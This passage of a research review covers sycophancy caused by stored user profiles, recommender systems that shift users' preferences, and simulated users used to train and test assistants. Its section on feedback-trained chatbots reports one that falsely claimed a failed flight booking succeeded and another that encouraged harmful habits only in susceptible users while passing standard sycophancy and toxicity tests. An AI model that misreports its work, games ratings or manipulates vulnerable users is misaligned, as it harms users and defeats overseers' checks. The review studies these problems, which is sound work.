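2p > 1 + 2(1 − p)

which means when p is above 75%. The coarse model protected users here because the system couldn't tell whom to flatter. The fault lies in the 2 points for agreement, and a better user model only helps the system to collect them.

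The language models in the study may not have done any such calculation, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a profile's accuracy from that of its relevance. Each message was written for a particular person, so the matching profile was likely to bear on its claim, while a stranger's profile usually was not. The profiles were also explicit and synthetic, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues present the study as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often real memories cause sycophancy. Still, it is a clear case of a more accurate picture of the user making the answers worse.

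### What real conversation histories change

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used chat histories from real people. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States brought their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, asking an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

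| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with a memory profile, in points | Change with the full history, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles contained less information than the histories they summarized, but had a much larger effect in three models. Jain and colleagues suggest that the accompanying instruction to personalize the answer may matter more than the profile's content. In the two models they could check, a model did not agree significantly more or less with users whose personalities it had inferred more accurately.

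Synthetic chats unrelated to the user also raised agreement in some models, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. In Meta's study, unrelated text slightly reduced agreement. The studies used different models and measures, and Meta's text was more technical, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. The Llama figures are the least reliable because the model wrote gibberish after many of the long histories, and the researchers excluded those cases.

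Jain and colleagues measured the mirroring of political views separately. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini wrote short explanations of a policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes, and participants rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Giving the models the history made no significant difference by itself. But the more accurately a model had inferred a participant's politics, as judged by the participant, the more closely its explanations matched their views. When a model had inferred the participant's politics very accurately, ratings were higher than when it had inferred nothing, by about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

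The two behaviours seem to require different amounts of information about the user. Almost anyone likes to hear that they did nothing wrong, so a model can say it without information about the person, but it needs information about someone's politics to mirror them. It is also less clear that such mirroring is a fault. A request to explain one possible policy has many reasonable answers, and Jain and colleagues accept that calling the mirroring excessive is a value judgement.

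Personal information doesn't always make a model agree with the user more. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly generated descriptions of their users. The descriptions generally made replies more emotionally validating and more hedged. When users asked for personal advice, however, the models more often challenged how the users had framed the problem, sometimes by reinterpreting it in light of the users' traits. On posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the descriptions did not change how much responsibility the models assigned to the user.

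In debates, the models became more open to the user's position. A longer test used one model, Qwen3 235B, which abandoned its position more often when the objections drew on detailed personal experience. Kelley and Riedl suggest that models behave more independently as advisers than as social equals. They used random descriptions, so their study doesn't show what an accurate profile would do, but it does show that a warmer reply can also be more critical.

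### What a profile leaves out

Coarseness still contributes to the problem, because a memory system keeps only part of a conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morality. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or the memories that a commercial system had extracted from it. They measured the share of questions that the model had answered correctly without context but now answered in line with the misconception.

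On moral questions, GPT-5.2 agreed with the user's misconception 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation and 41.2% of the time when given memories from a system called Mem0. On science and medical questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%. Mem0 reduced a typical moral conversation to about 47 tokens, mostly recording what the user had said and dropping the assistant's corrections. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%). With Zep, a system that also records the assistant's side, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%.

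The content of the stored profile affected sycophancy more than the amount of compression did. Bensal and colleagues replaced the memories with summaries of many different lengths and found less sycophancy at every length, with no consistent trend as length changed. A summary that recorded both sides, compressed about as much as the memories, lowered the rate of sycophancy on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8%. It also did slightly better on a separate test of remembering facts.

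When the simulated user had accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. Memory could also improve answers. When the user had been right and the model initially wrong, Mem0's memories led the model to the right answer on 87% of moral questions and 38% of the others. The model thus relied heavily on what the user had said, whether or not it was true.

Keeping the whole conversation can also make answers less accurate. On Xiang and colleagues' factual questions, the small model Qwen3-8B was right 49% of the time without memory and 31% with the full earlier dialogue. Bensal and colleagues tested much stronger models, which may be better at using the corrections in a long conversation.

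### Details that the user never supplied

A profile can also contain things that nobody said. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and asked for something personal, such as a gift idea, a dating profile or a description of the person's home. One person was a software engineer who had gone rock climbing and whose cat had knocked over a coffee. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked every claim about the person against the three facts. In a sample of 400 claims, it agreed with a human annotator 95% of the time on whether the claim was supported.

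Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims lacked adequate support, with an average of 41.6%. Of all claims, 10.5% were stereotypes, such as the idea that a software engineer's apartment has a modern, functional design. Another 31.1% had no basis at all, such as the claim that the climber wanted to meet someone who shared a passion for adventure. Most of the unsupported details were therefore invented, and finer demographic categories would not remove them.

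Stereotypes still influenced how much the models added. Unsupported claims made up 44.8% of the claims about people who fitted a stereotype and 37.0% of those about people who defied one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and can deadlift 500 pounds. When facts fit a familiar pattern, models seem to fill in the rest, much as Grundy did in response to a trigger.

The tasks partly explain the high rates. The researchers told the models to be specific and personal, and a model asked to describe a home it has never seen has to guess. That task had the highest rate, at 58%, while gift ideas had the lowest, at 27%. When the researchers instead asked the models to list what they could reasonably infer, the judge found only 0.7–4.6% of the claims incorrect. The models could mostly keep to the evidence when asked to, but they didn't when writing for the user.

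Self-assessment is a poor way to find out which model makes the fewest unsupported claims. Qwen3-8B classified 13% of its own claims as unsupported, while the judge classified 49% that way. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 58% and 43%. Self-assessment was more useful for finding which of a model's own answers contained the most unsupported claims.

Guesses do more harm if a memory system stores them as facts. Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot in which models updated profiles of two invented users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125. The models had instructions to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them, which encouraged this growth, but they did not reliably remove contradicted entries. For example, GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one user in the second round and kept the entry even after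 the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

None of these experiments measured whether invented details make an assistant more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' result for mismatched profiles suggests that a wrong detail about an unrelated matter may have little effect. But an invented detail usually extends something the user said, so it could act more like a matching profile. For example, if an assistant has recorded that someone is a careful investor because they once asked about index funds, it may be slower to question their next risky purchase.

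## When the system changes the person it is modelling

A system's outputs can change what a person wants, an effect called preference shift, whereas a stale or invented profile only misdescribes the person. A system that collects rewards over days or months can therefore collect more of them either by serving the person's tastes better or by moving those tastes towards something easier to serve.

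Suppose a day of gardening videos is worth 6 to a user and a day of political clips is worth 2. One day of political clips changes the user's tastes, so that from then on a day of political clips is worth 12 and a day of gardening videos is worth 1. The feed's daily reward is what its videos are worth to the user on that day.

| What the feed shows | Reward on day 1 | Reward on day 2 | Total reward | Total by initial tastes | Total by changed tastes |
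|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening on both days | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Political clips on both days | 2 | 12 | 14 | 4 | 24 |

The political clips earn more reward, although by the user's initial tastes they are worth only a third as much as gardening. A user model with fixed tastes can't represent this, because it predicts a total of 4 for the political clips. A system that learns by trial and error can still find the policy that earns more reward, without modelling why it does. Developers who assumed fixed tastes would see the total rise from 12 to 14 and conclude that the system had got better at finding what the user likes.

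A system that maximizes only today's reward would show gardening every day. Over n days, gardening earns 6n and political clips earn 12n − 10, so the incentive to change the user grows with the number of days over which the system adds up its rewards.

### How a short-sighted system can acquire the incentive

The training process can undo an attempt to fix this problem by making a system short-sighted. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied cases in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A feed scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, making its users more predictable, or driving away users who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. The incentive to show political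 clips is hidden from a feed that learns only from each day's reward.

They tested whether such incentives stay hidden with a game in which a program cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. A program that maximizes only its current reward should always defect, and with ordinary training the programs almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each one was still learning only from its immediate reward. When the learners were compared, those that tended to cooperate were more likely to have a reward raised by their own cooperation in the previous round, so the selection step copied them.

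A company that tests several versions of a feed for a few weeks and keeps the most engaging one may be running a similar selection step. Even if each version ranked posts only by the next click, the test would favour a version that happened to change its users in a way that made them engage more. This is an extrapolation from the very simple game that Krueger and colleagues studied.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next. It mostly worked in the game but failed in a simulated news recommender. Users in that simulation always became more interested in the topics they saw, so some drift was inevitable. Population-based training made the drift faster and larger, but only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

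### A recommender that learns to polarize

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) proposes a counterfactual test to separate deliberate-looking influence from side effects. The test compares the real system with the same system trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on users' preferences. If the two make different recommendations in at least one situation, the real system is exploiting what Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering.

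In one simulation, a recommender chose 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The simulation assumed that articles from the opposing side push people further towards their own side, as some research on social media has found. The recommender used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and its reward was the number of clicks.

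With left-wing users, the recommender began by showing left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's politics. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which few of these users clicked on, and spent the second half showing left-wing articles, which the users had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists could not be polarized in this simulation, so it showed them articles they liked. The first stage is ordinary user modelling, and without it the recommender could not have determined which way to polarize a user.

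The recommender could discover this strategy only because Kasirzadeh and Evans had built the effect into the simulated users. A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with the most-clicked source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training converged on the harmful policy when a fairly harmless one would have done almost as well. The result also suggests that a platform might be able to avoid the harm while losing very little reward.

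### Predicting shifts before deployment

A developer would ideally find out how a new recommender will change people before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this using records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose.

They first train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences u from the user's history. The network learns by predicting choices:

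P(next choice) = Σ P(choice | preferences u, items shown) × P(u | history)

The first factor is an assumed choice rule, a version of Boltzmann rationality, and the sum is over possible preferences. The developer then simulates the new recommender. It shows some items to the modelled user, who picks one, the choice is added to the history, and the cycle repeats. Running this simulation many times gives a forecast of how preferences would change.

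The developer must also decide which movements are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good changes. They specify "safe" ones and penalize departures from them. One safe reference is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences that the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for natural change. The training objective at each step is

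value by current preferences + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by "natural" preferences

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. A recommender loses points when the items a user chooses would not have appealed to the person the user was, or would otherwise have become.

In the test, simulated users had preferences that were points on a circle and tended to move towards tastes that the feed seemed likely to satisfy. Their choices were more predictable in some regions of the circle, so moving them there produced more engagement. The researchers trained short-sighted and long-term recommenders with and without the penalty. The table shows the value of the items that users chose, judged in three ways:

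| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By "natural" tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender had the highest engagement and the lowest sum. Its users ended up choosing things they would initially have found slightly worse than worthless. The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05, which is unsurprising because the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize it. The fall in engagement of about 30% is more informative, and a company might not accept it.

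These results come from training on the users' true dynamics, which a real developer wouldn't know. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-term recommenders on the learned model instead, the sums were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The learned model overestimated the sum without the penalty at 7.17 but still ranked the two correctly.

The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. The method also assumes a rule for how preferences lead to choices. It still worked reasonably well when they gave it a somewhat wrong rule, but real people's choices could depart from the rule in many more ways.

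### Why "natural" change is a doubtful standard

Random recommendations are a convenient baseline, but it is hard to see why they should define how a person ought to develop. They still depend on what is in the catalogue, and a person would not learn to love opera from a random selection of videos. Carroll and colleagues describe them as an approximation of an ideal in which users could survey all the content and had full control over how their own preferences changed.

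Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that the method ignores whether the user welcomes the change. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing one didn't enjoy a certain film. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recommender that gradually taught him to enjoy mushrooms would help him, but a penalty on departures from his initial or "natural" tastes would discourage it from doing so.

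People also care how a change comes about. Someone may be happy to acquire a taste by learning about a subject but object to acquiring the same taste through manipulation. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent before showing content that is likely to change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers. Asking for consent would still require the system to predict the change, so it complements the forecasting method. They also concede that a recommender could try to change the meta-preferences themselves. Meta-preferences are more stable than momentary tastes, but nobody knows how hard they would be to shift.

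Another approach removes the incentive without deciding which changes are good. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The paper's method scores an action by its effect on the reward, leaving out any effect that passes through the delicate part. In the gardening example, the system would calculate the second day's reward as if the user's tastes had not changed. Political clips would then score 2 + 2 = 4, less than gardening's 12.

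They illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1, and the short path would earn 10, but a person is in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person would stay in place whatever the agent does. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. By the same logic, a recommender would not try to make someone obsessed with politics, but it would cater to an existing obsession.

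The method also does nothing about unintended drift. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where users' interests changed more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but still changed. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if preferences are stable when nobody is trying to change them. The designer must also specify how preferences would have developed otherwise, so the problem of choosing a baseline remains.

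### Which self should the system serve?

Someone with health problems asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order a burger. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a case like this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which preferences count when a person's preferences change. They formalize the problem by letting the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change θ, and the person may judge the same action differently under each possible θ.

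In one of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates each exposure at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he rates it at +100. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a system could have, and each fails somewhere:

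| What the system maximizes | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | Over three or more steps, it pays to make Bob a conspiracy theorist |
| Satisfaction by the person's final preferences | It pays to convert Bob even in a single step |
| Satisfaction by the person's initial preferences | It makes Derek a miserable poet, and it would keep a Bob who began as a conspiracy theorist from changing his mind |
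| Satisfaction by the preferences the person would have had without the system | It still makes Derek a poet, and it gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with any influence on preferences forbidden | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | It serves clickbait, whose cost comes later |
| Satisfaction by one "correct" set of preferences | Someone has to choose them, and serving them can still lead the person away from them |
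| An outcome that every possible version of the person prefers to inaction | When the versions disagree strongly, only inaction qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are closest to the first row of this table, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. They also argue that RLHF is close to the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

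The table also shows why no single time horizon is safe. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives the system time to make up for any short-term losses they cause. A shorter one can hide damage that appears later, such as the trust users lose after clicking on clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The mathematics doesn't determine which self is right. Suppose Bob's numbers described someone who dreads exercise and comes to love it. Many people would then approve of the influence they objected to before, although the formal problem is the same. A designer therefore has to add a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann found that inferring what people want from their behaviour also requires one. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive answer, but are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other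 in acceptable ways without one.

### What happens on real platforms

The arguments so far show that an incentive to change people can exist, but not that real recommenders change them much. In 2022, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders influence people's preferences in undesirable ways in practice. Field studies since then have had mixed results.

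Part of the popular concern is that recommenders make people alike. Chaney and colleagues (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated recommenders trained on choices that their own recommendations had influenced. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation toolkit that includes this experiment, explains that the experiment isolates the feedback loop by comparing a recommender trained once with one retrained repeatedly on its users' choices. The feedback loop made users behave more alike without benefiting them correspondingly more. But these effects were measured against recommendations that best matched users' underlying preferences, so the simulation shows how behaviour can converge without showing that tastes do.

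Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tested whether YouTube's recommendations lead people to more partisan videos (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2023). They took the viewing histories of 125 real users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right content. For each user, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real user had watched, while the other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations.

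On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users did, and the difference was largest for the most partisan users. The accounts' viewing didn't become noticeably more extreme over time. When an account with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

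This is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations were pulling the typical viewer towards extremes after its 2019 changes. It is weaker evidence about whether recommendations changed people's tastes, because bots don't have tastes. The real users' choices may also have reflected years of earlier recommendations, and the comparison would count that influence as part of the users' own preferences.

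*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured attitudes directly. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The study lasted about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed it.

Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 55th percentile. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on how much they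 disliked the other party.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on political attitudes, although this part of the sample was about three times as large. This is probably because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and they keep following them after it is switched off. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election also found no political effects when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The X results suggest that such a test can miss changes that have already happened, but they don't show that Facebook's algorithm had caused any.

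According to Gauthier and colleagues, another independent study on X moved posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed, and this affected how people felt about the other party. Ranking can therefore influence these feelings, even though X's own algorithm had no measurable effect on them over seven weeks.

The measured shifts are small for most outcomes and absent for several. They also don't show that a feed changed people because doing so increased engagement. Switching to X's algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but nobody tested whether the change in opinions contributed to that. A feed that ranks posts by what a user is likely to do next can change opinions only as a side effect, like the drifting interests in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation.

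### Language models that target susceptible users

A chatbot can influence people more directly than a feed, because it writes its own arguments and can adapt them to the person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a chatbot learns when its reward is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

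When all the simulated users could be won over by harmful replies, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to give such replies. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and it agreed with extreme political opinions. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to try the harmful thing. This is preference shift, as in the gardening example, though the researchers acknowledge that the setting was unrealistic.

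A subtler case came from a flight-booking task in which the booking tool always failed and users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying. Because it still couldn't book flights, it tried to talk users out of wanting to travel, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

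Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users susceptible in conversations that resembled therapy. These users approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit, while the other 98% preferred responsible advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else.

It could do this because the conversations contained clues about which type of user was present. Suppose a user gives +1 to the kind of reply they approve of and −1 to the other. With no information about the user, encouragement earns 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 on average, so the chatbot should always be responsible. Encouragement pays only if the chance that this particular user is susceptible is above 50%. Now suppose that a certain phrase appears in the messages of 90% of susceptible users and 1% of the others. The chance that someone who uses it is susceptible is

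(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) = 65%

so the chatbot gains by encouraging everyone who uses the phrase, including the 35% who are not susceptible. If the phrase appeared in the messages of 5% of the others, the chance would be only 27%, and responsible advice would win again. A more accurate user model makes the targeting possible, just as an accurate profile can increase agreement with false beliefs.

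In the main experiment, the susceptible users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The result also held without such hints, so any clue that distinguishes the people who reward harmful replies is enough, even if it doesn't reveal a weakness. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer and can only learn what works on average.

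Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but no version of the filter was reliable. When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

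The susceptible users were language models instructed to approve of harmful replies, and the researchers set their share at 2%, so that figure is not an estimate of how many real people would respond this way. Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from this kind of feedback. The closest real case is the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI described general flattery rather than selective targeting. Most of the simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten, it became too unstable to produce more harmful behaviour than the short version. The experiment shows how a chatbot can learn to exploit weaknesses that users already have, but gives little evidence about whether one could learn to reshape a person's tastes over weeks.

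## Simulated users and written personas as stand-ins for people

The susceptible users in that experiment were language models, and Meta's test of stored profiles also used invented people. Developers also use such stand-ins to produce training conversations, score an assistant's answers, and play customers in tests of agents, which are assistants that can take actions such as changing a booking. Hiring people is slow and expensive, and a half-trained system may treat them badly. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), each conversation with a person cost $5.33 to $6.50, while a simulated one cost about ten cents.

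### How the stand-in becomes the objective

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in a typical way. A language model summarized the goal of a real conversation, such as rewriting a text concisely. A simulator received the summary, sometimes with a line of persona such as "Be Impatient", and wrote the user's messages. The assistant replied without seeing the summary, for up to five turns. Two more language models then scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and training made replies like those in high-scoring conversations more likely. The assistant was therefore maximizing

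expected score = Σ P(conversation | simulated user, assistant) × score(conversation)

The simulator shapes the first factor and the judges supply the second, so no real person directly affects the result. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the entire reward is the simulated user's own average rating. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an assistant can win approval without doing the task by exploiting a simulator's quirks, such as a tendency to agree with the assistant's mistakes.

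### Why a good assistant makes a poor user

Most user simulators are assistant models instructed to play a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue that assistant training makes them worse at this role. Assistants learn to write complete, orderly and cooperative text, whereas people type short or confusing messages, add details later and leave once they have what they wanted. The researchers trained a model called UserLM-8b to play the user, using the human side of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations.

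| Test | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the user's role when the assistant asks it for the answer | 39% | 94% |
| Keeps to its goal when the assistant suggests another | 71% | 95% |
| Ends conversations where the real user did (F1 score, out of 100) | 1 | 64 |
| Likelihood of human authorship, according to a detector | 3% | 80% |

In the first test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant said that it didn't know. When GPT-4o played the user, it usually then answered its own question. The smaller GPT-4o mini stayed in role 80% of the time, so a model that is a better assistant doesn't necessarily simulate users better.

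As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on coding and maths tasks when GPT-4o also simulated the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they did not run these tasks with people. UserLM-8b conveyed less of the information in the task than GPT-4o did (about 76%, compared with 85%) and more often added requirements that were not in the task, such as a name for a function. Some of the drop may have occurred because UserLM-8b was harder to help than a real user.

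### Simulated customers and real ones

Two studies from 2026 did include people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people in 15% of theirs. 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and to change course quietly, whereas people complained. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

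Simulators also rated the agent more leniently than people did. GPT-5.1 scored the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's length, although it slightly underestimated how often the agent had completed the task.

UserLM-8b scored only 62 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to real users. The best simulator scored 76, and groups of people compared with each other scored 93. UserLM-8b put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details in each message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. It was trained on open-ended chats, and Zhou and colleagues think it struggled to follow a complicated role. The human standard is also imperfect because the customers were crowdworkers playing a part, with no real flights at stake.

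In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the simulator moved an agent's success rate on τ-bench's shop tasks from 67% to 76%. They then gave 18 tasks, at six levels of difficulty, to people in four countries. For Americans, success rates differed from the simulated ones by 15 percentage points on average. The errors went in both directions, so they partly cancelled out. People succeeded on 31% of attempts at tasks where the simulated user had always failed, but on only 39% of attempts at tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Part of the gap on the always-failed tasks is probably a selection effect, because each task had only five simulated runs, and a task that failed all five might well succeed on a sixth.

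That effect can't explain the difference between groups, because they did the same tasks. The simulation was off by 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and by 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English, 39% of the time compared with 51%. So a developer who tested only on simulated users would have had a less accurate estimate of the agent's performance for the American group it served worse.

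### Training on simulated users and testing on people

Few researchers have trained an assistant on simulated users and then tested it on people. Suh and colleagues describe their study as the first systematic one of how the choice of simulator affects the outcome. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. The table also gives the judges' scores, rescaled to 100, for the assistants in conversations with each simulator.

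| Simulator used in training | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the simulator trained on real messages | How often people preferred it to the original assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Language model playing a user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points, but people had no detectable preference for the resulting assistant. Training with the simulator built from real messages produced a modest but real improvement. On an automated test, giving the role-playing simulator personas and real opening messages helped, but it still did worse than the simulator trained on real messages. Using a larger model brought a significant gain only for the simulator trained on real messages. The simulator's training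 data mattered more than its general ability, at least for writing tasks and a three-billion-parameter assistant.

Making simulated users more difficult is not enough to fix the problem. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with users who left things out. In one set of results, these agents' performance dropped less when users became less forthcoming, but only because it was lower with forthcoming users to begin with. Real people can also be easier than simulated ones. In a small check for *UserRL* (2025), five doctoral students played the users, and the models tended to do better with them because the students gave hints.

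### What a persona prompt calls up

Developers often add personas to make simulated users more varied. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether a model can stand in for members of a group. They recruited 3,200 people, some of whom answered as members of a group while others imitated a group to which they didn't belong. They compared these answers with those of four language models for 16 identities, such as "Black woman" or "person with impaired vision". Each model gave 100 answers per identity to each question.

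The models' answers were often more like outsiders' imitations of a group than like its members' own answers. When the models were asked what life in America is like for a White person, their answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons (four models, six measures of similarity). The count was 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 spoke about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The researchers found no such effect in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

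Wang and colleagues trace this to the training text. People rarely state their identity alongside what they write, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone else writing about blind people. A model prompted with that phrase then reproduces the outsider's description. Prompts that used names typical of Black men and women, instead of explicit labels, usually produced answers closer to those of group members.

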